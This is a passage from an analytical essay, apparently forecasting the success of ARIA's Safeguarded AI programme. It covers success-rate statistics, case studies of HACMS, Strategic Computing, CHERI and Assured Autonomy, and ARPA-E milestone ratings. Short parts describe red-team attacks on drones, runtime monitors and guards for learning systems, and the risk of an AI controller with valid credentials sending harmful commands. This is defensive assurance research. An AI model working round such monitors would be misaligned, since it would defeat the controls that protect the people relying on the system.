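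If r were 30 per cent, the average would be 13.2 and the standard deviation about 3.0. The actual result of 22 would be 2.9 standard deviations above the average, which rules out 30 per cent. If r were 36 per cent, the average would be 15.8 and the standard deviation 3.2, so 22 would be just close enough to the average to keep 36 per cent in the interval. The same reasoning gives the upper limit, and the interval is roughly 36 to 64 per cent.

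For smaller samples it is much wider:

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 44 (Rapid Innovation projects) | 50% | 36–64% |
| 12 of 18 (DARPA's 1991 programmes) | 67% | 44–84% |
| 5 of 10 (illustration) | 50% | 24–76% |
| 5 of 9 (1991, without insertion programmes and consortia) | 56% | 27–81% |

If five of GAO's ten DARPA programmes had transitioned, the true rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters, even if everyone agreed about the barnacle case. The last row leaves out the programmes that least resemble high-risk research. This makes the 1991 cases more relevant, but the nine that remain are compatible with almost any rate a reasonable person would have guessed beforehand.

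An interval also accounts only for random variation. GAO's 44 projects came from the first year of a new programme and were the earliest to finish, so they may not represent the rest. For DoD's 670 awards, the same method gives a narrow interval of about 53 to 61 per cent, but this does not show how many of the expected transitions took place.

### Why a low rate can go with a high return

All of these rates treat one success as equal to another. Suppose two agencies each run twenty programmes at £50m apiece, and spend £1bn in total:

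| | Ambitious agency | Cautious agency |
|---|---|---|
| Successful programmes | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Value of each success | One worth £5bn, three worth £60m | £80m |
| Total value | £5.18bn | £1.12bn |
| Value for each £1 spent | £5.18 | £1.12 |

The ambitious agency fails four times as often as it succeeds, but it still produces more than four times as much value as the cautious agency. Nearly all of that value comes from a single programme. Without it, the agency would still have had three successes, but it would have produced only £180m of value from about £1bn of spending.

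Real returns do seem this uneven. Ruegg found that the estimated net benefits from the top performers among the first 50 Advanced Technology Program projects exceeded the cost of the entire programme up to then, including hundreds of other awards. NIST, the standards agency that ran the programme, published case studies of four projects from its own laboratories. Their net present value (benefits minus costs, with future amounts discounted) ranged from $11 million to more than $8 billion.

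These figures need some caution because analysts chose which projects to value, and some of the benefits were forecasts. For a group of 24 software projects, the Advanced Technology Program reports benefits of 10.5 times the cost, counting the costs of all 24 projects but the benefits of only eight. The economists did not value the other 16 in detail, so the result is not strong evidence that a few projects produced most of the benefits. The estimate is conservative in one respect, since any benefits from those 16 would raise it.

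DARPA's history is similar. Richardson rated only six products as "disruptive", meaning that they dramatically changed how the military operates. They include stealth aircraft technology and the internet. DARPA had spent about $60 billion over the forty years, in 2001 prices, and an argument that this was worthwhile would depend heavily on those six products. None of the roughly 50 products from the 1990s was rated disruptive. Richardson mentions that DARPA may have become more cautious by then, or that ten years may be too short a time to recognise a disruptive product, but the list does not show which explanation is right.

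A bad agency can make this argument too, because even good agencies go long periods without a breakthrough. If each programme at the ambitious agency had a one-in-twenty chance of producing a £5bn result, twenty programmes would still produce none 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

One large success in twenty programmes also leaves the rate of such successes uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 24 per cent. An average programme at the ambitious agency would barely recover its £50m cost at the lower rate, but would return about 24 times as much at the higher one. The agency's return is far more uncertain than its success rate because it depends almost entirely on how often the rarest outcome occurs.

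An agency's successful programmes can make up for its failed ones, but Safeguarded AI is a single £59m programme with no others to offset its failure. The possibility of an enormous benefit may justify ARIA in funding it, but does not make it more likely to succeed. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately how likely the programme is to succeed and how much a success would be worth.

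## How did the closest earlier programmes turn out?

Four earlier programmes are closer to proofs about AI than barnacle research or grid batteries are. Three of them tried to provide assurance: one for vehicle software, one for processors and one for machines that learn. The fourth was DARPA's billion-dollar attempt at machine intelligence in the 1980s. For each, it helps to ask what the planners first promised, what the programme cost, what they could show at the end, and what people were using five or more years later.

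### HACMS

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) is the nearest precedent for ARIA's cybersecurity work. DARPA wanted technology for building computer-controlled machines that are functionally correct and suitably safe and secure, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for UAV cyber security programme*. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, won the contract for the aircraft. The plan was to start from scratch and generate much of the code semi-automatically. The programme had three 18-month phases, and its demonstrations finished in 2017. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* put the aircraft project at $18 million. DARPA also paid for work on cars, so the whole programme cost more.

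The fullest account is *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). All three managed HACMS at some point, and Fisher now runs ARIA, so they have good reason to present the programme favourably, but they are candid about its limits.

DARPA began by hiring a red team, an independent group paid to break in, and gave it six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could connect to a small commercial quadcopter in mid-flight, make the aircraft ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then take over the flying.

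The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs. One was open to everybody for experiments, and specialists then applied the techniques to a restricted one. For aircraft, the open vehicle was the quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots.

On the quadcopter, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of it in new languages that rule out certain kinds of error by design. Cofer (2018) describes the last step, in which software tools automatically built the final system from a verified model of its architecture. The team proved three properties of the whole system:

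- The software never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Many of the commonest attacks depend on making a program do exactly that.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- If a well-formed message with the right credentials reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The red team got another six weeks, again with the source code and design documents, and could not disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

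The second phase was a harder test. Real vehicles contain software that nobody will ever verify, so the researchers added some, a camera application running on the Linux operating system. They confined it with seL4, a verified kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. seL4 kept Linux in one partition and the security-critical code in another. DARPA then gave the red team full control of the Linux partition, as if a break-in had already succeeded.

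The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was in the air, but the quadcopter kept flying. They could not break out of the partition on the helicopter either. DARPA reports that they failed again with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. The helicopter had flown with the new software 18 months ahead of schedule.

For the final phase, the researchers assumed that the enemy had inside help. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes a flight in which rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the helicopter's mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still flew safely, which was the goal of the design.

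This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Few commercial products face six weeks of professional attack from people who have the source code, and DARPA could compare results from before and after the work. Still, a red team's failure shows only that those people found no way in during that time. In August 2021 DARPA invited anyone to attack the quadcopter at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reported that nobody succeeded. A few days of attacks at a convention add only a little to the evidence from six weeks of attacks with the source code.

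The proofs covered less than the demonstrations might suggest. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and they did not rule out jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. The researchers proved full functional correctness only for selected parts of the software, meaning that those parts do exactly what their specifications require. These included seL4 and a "geofence", which overrides the controls if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. For much of the remaining code, the guarantee covered only memory handling, so the code could still fly the aircraft badly.

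The HACMS threat model also left out commands that look harmless but cause a failure, whether they come from an attacker or an unskilled pilot, as *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out. The third property on the list above makes this slightly worse, because it guarantees that the quadcopter will act on such a command if the credentials are right. This gap matters a good deal for AI, because an AI controller has valid credentials and the danger lies in the commands it sends.

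It is harder to say who uses the results. DARPA (2025) reports that the tools are publicly available and have been transferred to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. DARPA's case study adds that the agency has applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but it doesn't name any organisation that has adopted them. During the last phase, researchers studied how to transfer the tools to ground robots, ships' control systems and other military equipment. Every study produced a report, but only some included a working proof of concept.

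Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports that the company won a further contract to apply HACMS technology in support of US Navy programmes. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits HACMS with a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, a US defence law. If the clause obliges anyone to use formal methods, it counts as a changed requirement. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award* announced that DARPA had given HACMS its highest award for lasting impact. But Galois was one of the contractors, and an agency's award to its own programme is weaker evidence than one named customer would be.

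HACMS looks like a clear technical success followed by some adoption that nobody has properly documented. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues hoped for a virtuous cycle in which military buyers would demand proofs, contractors would learn to supply them, and the same companies would then make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. Nine years later, ARIA is paying researchers to remove much the same obstacles they listed, so progress has evidently not been very fast.

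DARPA's programme also had a head start because seL4 and a verified compiler called CompCert already existed. Fisher and colleagues say that both were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. ARIA's cybersecurity teams can build on the same tools, but it is hard to name an equivalent for the other half of Safeguarded AI's original plan, the world models and safety specifications.

### Strategic Computing

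DARPA launched Strategic Computing in 1983 to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for recognisable products, so the plan promised one for each service: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

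*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history commissioned by DARPA, which let the two historians see records that outsiders could not. DARPA never gave them everything they asked for, and some of their best documents came from the garages and attics of former staff. One official tried to cancel the contract because a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman finished the book after the funding had stopped, which is a reason to trust it a little more.

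The vehicle had the clearest goal. It was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back. The planners thought it would need an "expert system", a program that reasons from written rules, that could apply about 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems applied 50 to 100. The vehicle's vision system needed computers hundreds of times faster than those available, and all this had to run on less than a kilowatt.

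At its demonstration in November 1987, the vehicle averaged 14 km/h along a road, with a top speed of 20 km/h, and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. That was better than the schedule required for the year. Some months earlier, it had become the first autonomous vehicle to drive off-road along a route it had planned from a digital map. But it was still far short of the original goal, and the first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle and showed little interest. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

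The pilot's assistant produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too. Only the Navy got roughly what the plan had offered, in two expert systems for planning and analysis. DARPA failed in its larger ambition to create software that could reason about any subject and see in any setting. Engineers could build expert systems for particular jobs but not one general enough to use elsewhere.

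Quite a lot survived, however. By late 1989 a speech recogniser called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from new speakers, with 94 per cent accuracy at close to normal speed. The work on speech and language met or exceeded its goals, and some of it reached commercial products. The programme helped show that computers with thousands of processors working in parallel were practical, although they were hard to program and one of the main manufacturers, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994. Carnegie Mellon University built a series of self-driving research vehicles, one of which reached 62 miles per hour on a highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely disregarded. The university was still running such vehicles when the book came out in 2002, nine years after the programme ended.

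According to some accounts reported by Roland and Shiman, a military logistics planning program called DART contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything that Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They don't show the calculation, so the claim is best treated as an anecdote. Strategic Computing as a whole cost $1,000,417,775.68, a figure that Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

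In their view, the programme failed because its parts never connected. DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research meant to make them possible, so the vehicle's engineers had to use existing technology. Safeguarded AI runs a similar risk, since its toolkit and the applications meant to show the toolkit's value are both due before the end of 2027.

In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, Gwern puts more weight on timing and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The two explanations lead to different advice, because better coordination cannot achieve a goal that is twenty years too early. Roland and Shiman partly concede this when they write that the program "went where the technology allowed". If timing matters most, Safeguarded AI may be luckier than Strategic Computing was, because AI is now improving faster than Safeguarded AI's planners expected.

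In the late 1980s DARPA's managers quietly moved Strategic Computing away from machine intelligence and towards very fast computers for scientific problems. Funding continued under the old budget heading until 1993. Roland and Shiman think this let a billion-dollar programme escape a proper review. ARIA has at least published the reasons for its own changes of direction.

### Digital Security by Design

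Digital Security by Design is a British example of good technology with too few users. It began in 2019 with £70 million from the government and an expected £117 million from industry. It aimed to replace the insecure processor designs on which practically all computing depends.

Programs find their data using pointers, numbers that give a location in memory. An ordinary processor will follow a pointer to almost any location, so one bug can let an attacker read or overwrite memory that should be off limits. Errors of this kind account for about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. The CHERI project, led by the University of Cambridge, aims to prevent them by replacing pointers with "capabilities", which carry limits that the hardware enforces.

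Chip makers will not build processors that have no software, developers will not write software for chips that nobody makes, and most customers do not know that there is a problem. The programme was meant to break this deadlock by paying the chip designer Arm to develop a prototype board called Morello. When the project was announced, the Cambridge researchers wrote on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), that they expected the board to be available from 2021.

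Arm delivered a working board with a formally verified design. The official evaluation, UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for the national research funder, calls the programme a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs. Several of the numbers are impressive:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private co-investment | £117m | £238m |
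| Other government funding | £6m | £30m |
| Master's and doctoral degrees | 30 | 54 |
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Companies that judged the board favourably | 200 | Missed |
| Products on the market, July 2025 | None set for that date | 0 |

More than half of the private money was "aligned" investment, which companies such as Google and Microsoft spent outside the funded projects. This spending is a sign of interest, but the companies might have spent some of it without the programme. Fewer than the intended 200 companies took part. UKRI reports that 80 per cent of survey respondents liked the board, but the survey had only 14 respondents, six of them businesses.

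The zero in the last row is the most important result. The planners had expected Arm to put CHERI into a standard processor design, from which it would spread to most of the world's phones. UKRI now thinks this unlikely in the medium term, because too much existing software would need updating and no big phone or software company is asking for it. The same evaluation says that individual programs need only minimal changes. Even minimal changes add up in a large system. If one line in a thousand needs changing, an operating system with 50 million lines needs 50,000 changes, all of which need testing.

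CHERI may still reach the market by another route. In 2022 Microsoft announced a version for microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside sensors and medical devices. It had developed this version without the programme's money, but the programme then paid for test boards based on the design. By mid-2025 three companies had announced CHERI processors, with the first sales expected around the end of that year. A fair five-year check on adoption is not due until 2030. But while the programme was still running, the government already needed to commission separate research, DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), on how to get anybody to use the technology.

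### Assured Autonomy

Assured Autonomy is the closest match to the AI side of Safeguarded AI because, unlike the programmes above, it tried to guarantee the behaviour of systems that learn. DARPA (2017) announced it as a way to make machines such as driverless vehicles and drones more predictable as their surroundings change.

Engineers normally certify a system once, on the assumption that it will not change afterwards. A system that keeps learning breaks that assumption. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme therefore aimed for "continual assurance", in which designers would make a provisional case that the system is safe, then monitor and update that case for as long as it operates.

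In the structure DARPA presented to applicants, the provisional case rested on formal verification, simulation and ordinary testing. This evidence held only under stated assumptions. Monitors would watch the running system, and guards would step in to keep it safe. For example, if a drone's vision system were guaranteed only for daylight, a monitor could detect dusk and hand control to a simpler system or tell the drone to land. These monitors and guards clearly resemble ARIA's gatekeeper and backup controller.

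Partway through its Assured Autonomy programme, DARPA (2020) still described machine learning as inherently unpredictable and without the mathematical framework that guarantees need. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the programme's own summary, lists an architecture and a toolbox for assuring learning systems, which researchers shared through an academic platform and planned to release through the Department of Defense. It also lists safety workshops, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, and publications in leading conferences. According to the summary, challenges remain for safety-critical uses.

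These are decent results for a research field, but they mostly serve other researchers. In May 2022 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still describing the programme by its aims in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). It is hard to find evidence that anyone operates a vehicle with the toolbox, or a figure for the programme's total cost. Military users do not always disclose what they use, so adoption is best scored as "unknown".

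DARPA has since funded another programme on the subject, ANSR, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*, it starts from the question of how to build AI that is robust, assured and trustworthy. DARPA probably did not think its earlier work had answered that question, since it funded a new programme to study it.

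### How much four cases can teach

Here is how the four programmes score on the outcomes defined earlier. The entries are judgements, and some of them are generous.

| | Technical result | Adoption | Wider use | Changed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Yes | Some, mostly unnamed | Tools are public, extent of use unclear | Perhaps, through a clause in US law |
| Strategic Computing | No for the vehicle, yes for speech | Yes, for the Navy's planning systems | Yes, in speech and parallel computing | None obvious |
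| Digital Security by Design | Yes | None by July 2025 | Microsoft and others are developing CHERI chips | Governments mention CHERI but do not require it |
| Assured Autonomy | Partial | Unknown | Among researchers | Unknown |

The four programmes in this table are too few to give a useful base rate. If a forecaster judges that only HACMS delivered its main goal to users, the success rate is one in four, and the method used earlier for small samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 70 per cent.

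The four are also not a random sample, because people remember some programmes far better than others. Suppose an agency has run 100 programmes and 20 produced something lasting. If people remember 80 per cent of those 20 but only 20 per cent of the rest, they remember 16 successes and 16 failures. They would then estimate the success rate at 50 per cent, when it is really 20 per cent.

The records of these programmes suggest that something like this happens. HACMS has an award, a flattering case study and a paper by its managers. Strategic Computing is missing from the successes that DARPA's directors list for Congress, and its history was nearly left unfinished. Assured Autonomy's results are already the hardest to trace, although it is much more recent than the other two. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a billion-dollar disappointment is a better subject for a book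 than a modest one. Programmes that worked moderately well and upset nobody are the most likely to go unrecorded.

A researcher could build a better sample from DARPA's budget documents by listing every software assurance programme that began between, say, 2005 and 2015. They could then find out what became of each, much as Richardson did for the programmes of 1991. Until somebody does that, the rates in the previous section are a safer starting point for a forecast, even though they come from less similar research.

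Single cases are more useful for showing what is possible. One helicopter is enough to refute the claim that formal methods cannot protect a complicated vehicle, even if many other programmes failed and were forgotten. No result from Assured Autonomy refutes the same claim about machines that learn.

The cases also help explain where adoption stalls. Adoption of CHERI depended on phone companies rewriting their software, and adoption of DARPA's driverless vehicle depended on the army wanting one. Both decisions belonged to people outside the programmes. The Navy's planning systems did better partly because the Navy helped pay for them and worked on them with DARPA from early on. So for each thing Safeguarded AI produces, a forecaster should find out who would have to change their systems to use it, and whether those people have put in any money or staff.

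## What do milestones reveal before a programme ends?

The four programmes above are easier to judge now than when they were running. Safeguarded AI has about a year left, and until it ends, outsiders will have to judge its projects mainly by their milestones. ARPA-E offers the best evidence on how much outsiders can learn from milestones, because it let outside researchers analyse its internal records. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of no other quantitative study that used an ARPA agency's own data.

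### Green, yellow and red

After ARPA-E selects a project, it negotiates a budget, a timetable and technical milestones with the team. At each quarterly review, the programme director gives the project a colour. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) defines the colours as follows:

- **Green:** the project is on track and meeting its milestones.
- **Yellow:** it has missed milestones but can recover.
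- **Red:** it has missed significant go/no-go milestones and may not be able to recover.

Directors rate technical progress, cost and schedule separately, then give an overall rating. In ARPA-E's first six years, the overall rating was green in 55 per cent of quarters, yellow in 38 per cent and red in 7 per cent. About 61 per cent of projects never had a red quarter, and 9 per cent were green throughout.

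ARPA-E terminated 25 projects early, and 22 of them were red in their final quarter. But most projects that turn red survive. The National Academies give the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another. If 39 per cent of them were red at some point, those 22 were 13 per cent of the red projects using the first total, or 24 per cent using the second. ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project after a set number of red quarters. A lead researcher's illness could cause two in a row, and a director may reasonably decide to wait.

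The National Academies also report how ratings change from one quarter to the next:

| This quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Ratings tend to persist, and a yellow project is more likely to improve than to get worse. The table also implies that a green project has about a 3 per cent chance of being red two quarters later. That is the sum of three routes: turning red and staying red (0.01 × 0.66), turning yellow and then red (0.21 × 0.08), and staying green and then turning red (0.78 × 0.01). A red project has about a 13 per cent chance of being green two quarters later (0.66 × 0.05 + 0.29 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.78).

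If projects never ended, the mix of colours would settle where as many projects entered each colour as left it. If R, Y and G are the shares of red, yellow and green projects, this means that 0.34R = 0.08Y + 0.01G for red and 0.22G = 0.05R + 0.21Y for green. Since the shares add up to one, the long-run mix is about 12 per cent red, 44 per cent yellow and 45 per cent green (the total is 101 because of rounding).

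That mix is worse than the real one, probably because real projects end before they reach it. If every project starts green and runs for 11 quarters, a typical length, the same odds give an average of 7 per cent red, 35 per cent yellow and 58 per cent green, which is close to what ARPA-E recorded. Under those odds, 8 per cent of projects would always be green, against an actual 9 per cent. The model is less accurate on red ratings. It predicts that 70 per cent of projects would never have one, but the actual figure is 61 per cent.

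The same method gives the chance that a project will be red at various times in the future:

| Rating now | In 1 quarter | In 2 quarters | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 46% | 26% | 15% |
| Yellow | 8% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Green | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

A project rated red now is almost four times as likely as one rated green to be red a year from now, which is roughly how long Safeguarded AI has left. Two years out, the current rating makes little difference to that likelihood.

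All this assumes that a project's next rating depends only on its present one, that the odds are the same for every project and every quarter, and that no project is terminated. None of these assumptions is quite true. A project that has been red for a year is probably in worse trouble than one that has just turned red, so real ratings are probably informative for somewhat longer than the table implies. The published odds are also rounded, so the 1 per cent chance of going from green to red could be between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

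### The person who gives the rating

A more serious problem is that the directors who give the ratings also run the projects, and usually chose them. Some of the persistence in the ratings may therefore come from directors who are slow to change their minds. In *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, writes that closing a project is a personal risk for the director, because a peer, or a past or future employer, may be leading it. But a director who closes a weak project can spend the money on a better one, which is a reason to rate projects honestly.

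If directors routinely protected the projects they chose, one might expect their successors to mark those projects down, so changes of director provide a partial check. Many projects outlast their director's term, and 70 per cent had at least one change. After allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length, the National Academies found no significant relationship between a change of director and early termination, a final green rating or a final red one. Projects that changed director were more likely to file a patent application.

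This is mildly reassuring about Safeguarded AI, which has also changed director. But ARPA-E plans for turnover and has support staff who stay with a project when its director leaves. Harm from turnover could also be too modest to detect in a few hundred projects. And new directors might adopt their predecessors' optimism.

### What it is worth to be able to stop

To see what a go/no-go milestone is worth, suppose a project costs £1m in its first year and £2m after that. It has a 20 per cent chance of producing something worth £12m; otherwise it produces nothing. The whole project costs £3m for an expected return of £2.4m, so the funder should turn it down.

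Now add a milestone at the end of the first year, and suppose that the funder stops the project if it misses. The value of the milestone depends on how often it is passed by projects that would eventually succeed ("good") and by those that would not ("bad"):

| Milestone | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So easy that everyone passes | 100% | 100% | 20% | −£0.6m |
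| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 43% | £0.32m |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 75% | £0.12m |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | £1m |

With the moderate milestone, 18 per cent of all projects are good and pass, while 24 per cent are bad and pass. The funder always pays £1m, and pays a further £2m in the 42 per cent of cases where the project passes, for an 18 per cent chance of £12m. The milestone therefore makes an unattractive project worth funding without improving its technology.

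The strict milestone gives an outsider much better evidence, since three quarters of the projects that pass it go on to succeed. But it is less useful to the funder, because it stops two in five of the projects that would have worked. A sensible director may therefore prefer milestones that are less informative than an outside forecaster would like.

Economists call such choices "real options". In the business research that Azoulay and colleagues cite, they include delaying, abandoning, shrinking or expanding a project, and they are worth more when the outcome is more uncertain. An agency that deliberately picks risky projects therefore has good reason to use them. The funder can also stop before paying anyone, as ARIA did when it cancelled funding calls under Safeguarded AI.

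*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to study how the agency's directors exercise these options. Directors changed projects often, especially their timelines. They reacted more to poor performance than to strong, as a funder would to limit its losses. Projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. The directors may have correctly spotted the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done damage, since a team that planned three years of work may have little to publish after two. The comparison cannot fully separate these explanations.

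In practice, ARPA-E rarely stops projects early. Its 25 early terminations amount to 6 or 11 per cent of completed projects, depending again on which total is used. When a project runs into difficulty, the agency usually seems to give it more time. It extended projects by half a year on average, and added $0.2 million to awards that averaged $2.3 million.

### Could anyone have known at the start?

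Milestones would matter much less if experts could pick the successful projects beforehand. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) partly tests whether they can. It uses reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E's targeted programmes between 2009 and 2015, and results for 165 completed projects that had received a total of $393 million.

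Goldstein and Kearney drew a hypothetical cut-off for each programme to find the projects that a conventional funder would have rejected. One battery programme, for example, funded nine of 74 proposals, so its cut-off was the ninth-highest average score. Of the 165 completed projects, 55 per cent had scored below their programme's cut-off. They then compared these projects with the rest, allowing for the programme, type of organisation and initial award size. The intervals below follow from the standard errors they report.

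| Short-term result | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for low-scoring projects, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −16 to +13 |

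("Market engagement" covers private follow-on funding, further work with a government partner, a new company, a stock-market flotation, an acquisition or a commercial product.)

The differences are small and go in both directions. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the low-scoring projects performed equally well on average, which is slightly too strong given how wide the intervals are. Low-scoring projects could have been anywhere from 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application.

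They also repeated the comparison using each proposal's lowest score, and again using its highest, for 15 comparisons in all. Two of these suggested a real difference. Projects that ranked poorly on their lowest score were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application (standard error 6.6) and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results (standard error 6.2). A single hostile reviewer may have noticed a real weakness. But the second result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, where one or two of 15 comparisons would be expected to appear significant by chance.

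Among the projects ARPA-E funded, the average review score was a poor guide to early results, so a forecaster has good reason to wait for evidence from the work itself. This does not show that review scores are useless. Directors picked the low-scoring proposals they funded from a larger pile, presumably because they saw merit that the average score had missed. Nobody knows how the other low-scoring proposals would have done, or the high-scoring ones that directors turned down.

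### Three ways to be misled

Milestones can mislead even when everyone involved is honest, because directors and teams rewrite them. At least 45 per cent of ARPA-E's projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 per cent had such changes at least once a year on average. The true rates of revision are probably higher, because ARPA-E's database had no separate way to record a change to a milestone's target or date.

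The National Academies describe how milestones change during a project. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower it, postpone it or drop it. If the team passes easily, the director may make later milestones harder. This is good management, because a team should not spend a year pursuing a target that its own data have shown to be pointless. But it means that a project rated green may be meeting its original target or a much easier replacement. Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but ARPA-E had not recorded why it made each change, so nobody could tell which caused which.

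Milestones may also be too easy from the start, because ARPA-E's teams, like ARIA's, help to set their own, and neither the team nor the director gains much from an early public failure. Adam Russell, a former programme manager at DARPA and its intelligence counterpart IARPA, sees the same temptation for whole agencies. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he warns that an ARPA under pressure will look for problems with straightforward solutions and produce "window-dressing successes".

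According to Russell, the unofficial consensus is that between 5 and 30 per cent of an ARPA's programmes should succeed. At ARPA-E, 61 per cent of projects were never rated red. Projects and programmes are not the same thing, but suppose 30 per cent of projects eventually succeed. Even if none of those successes was ever rated red, they would make up only about half of the projects that were never red (0.30 ÷ 0.61). At a 5 per cent success rate, they would make up about one in twelve. Some projects may have avoided a red rating because they had not reached the difficult part.

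The third problem is that milestones measure what a team produces during the project, but people use the results later. The National Academies show that early performance can mislead, using a history of data storage that tracks performance per dollar. Around 1970, magnetic disks seemed about to overtake printed paper, but they made only modest gains for the next 15 years. Magnetic tape seemed to have levelled off before it overtook paper. Both were ahead of paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development. Punch cards also improved but never caught up. An evaluator who judged these technologies on a three-year trend could easily have backed the wrong one.

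Gerbi's standard avoids the long wait. She argues that a project fails only if nobody passes on its lessons. That attitude is healthy inside an agency, since a clear report of a dead end can save other teams years of work. But it is much too generous as a test of success, because a programme could pass it without producing any working technology.

### Writing a more informative milestone

The table of hypothetical milestones suggests that a milestone is informative if projects that will eventually succeed are much more likely to pass it than projects that will not. It therefore has to test whatever is most likely to make the project fail, early enough for the funder to act on the result. Like the tests for a whole programme, it needs an independent judge. If the target changes, the original should stay on the record along with the reason for the change.

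Here is a poor milestone for the verified SSH software discussed earlier:

> By month 12, the team will have verified 10,000 lines of code.

A weak team could pass this milestone by choosing the easiest 10,000 lines or by proving something trivial about them, and a strong team might miss it because it wrote the same program in 4,000 lines. The milestone also does not measure how much expert labour the proofs require, which is the main obstacle to wider use of formal methods.

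This one is better:

> On 1 June 2027, an engineer with no stake in the project will choose a feature the software lacks. Within ten working days, the team will add it and publish a complete proof that passes the checker, without weakening the specification or adding assumptions. An unmodified standard SSH client must still be able to log in.

A team that built its proof by hand over several years, and would have to redo much of it after every change, will probably fail, while a team whose AI tools have reduced the work of proving has a good chance of passing. The last sentence guards against software that is provably secure but that nobody can connect to. The outside engineer needs some judgement to choose a feature of reasonable size.

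Passing would still not show that anybody wants the software. A second milestone could be for a water company to assign one of its own engineers to a trial by the same date, since contributing staff shows more serious interest than signing a letter of support. This would suit a project close to a product but could harm earlier research. The National Academies make a similar point about ARPA-E, where milestones for attracting investment could burden teams that do not yet know whether their technology works.

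Russell recommends that agencies record their managers' own predictions of success, estimate the risk of each project and track how many fail. Agencies could do the same for milestones with almost no extra work. If a director gives each of twenty milestones a 60 per cent chance of being met, the team should meet about twelve. If it meets all twenty, either the team was remarkably good or the milestones were easier than the director believed, and an outsider should give less weight to the next milestone.

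## How can progress in verification be measured?

The usual measures for a verified-software milestone are the cost of a proof, benchmark scores, the range of systems that proofs can cover, and resistance to attack. AI changed several of these greatly in 2026, but software can do well on any one of them and still be unfit to protect anything.

### What proofs cost before AI

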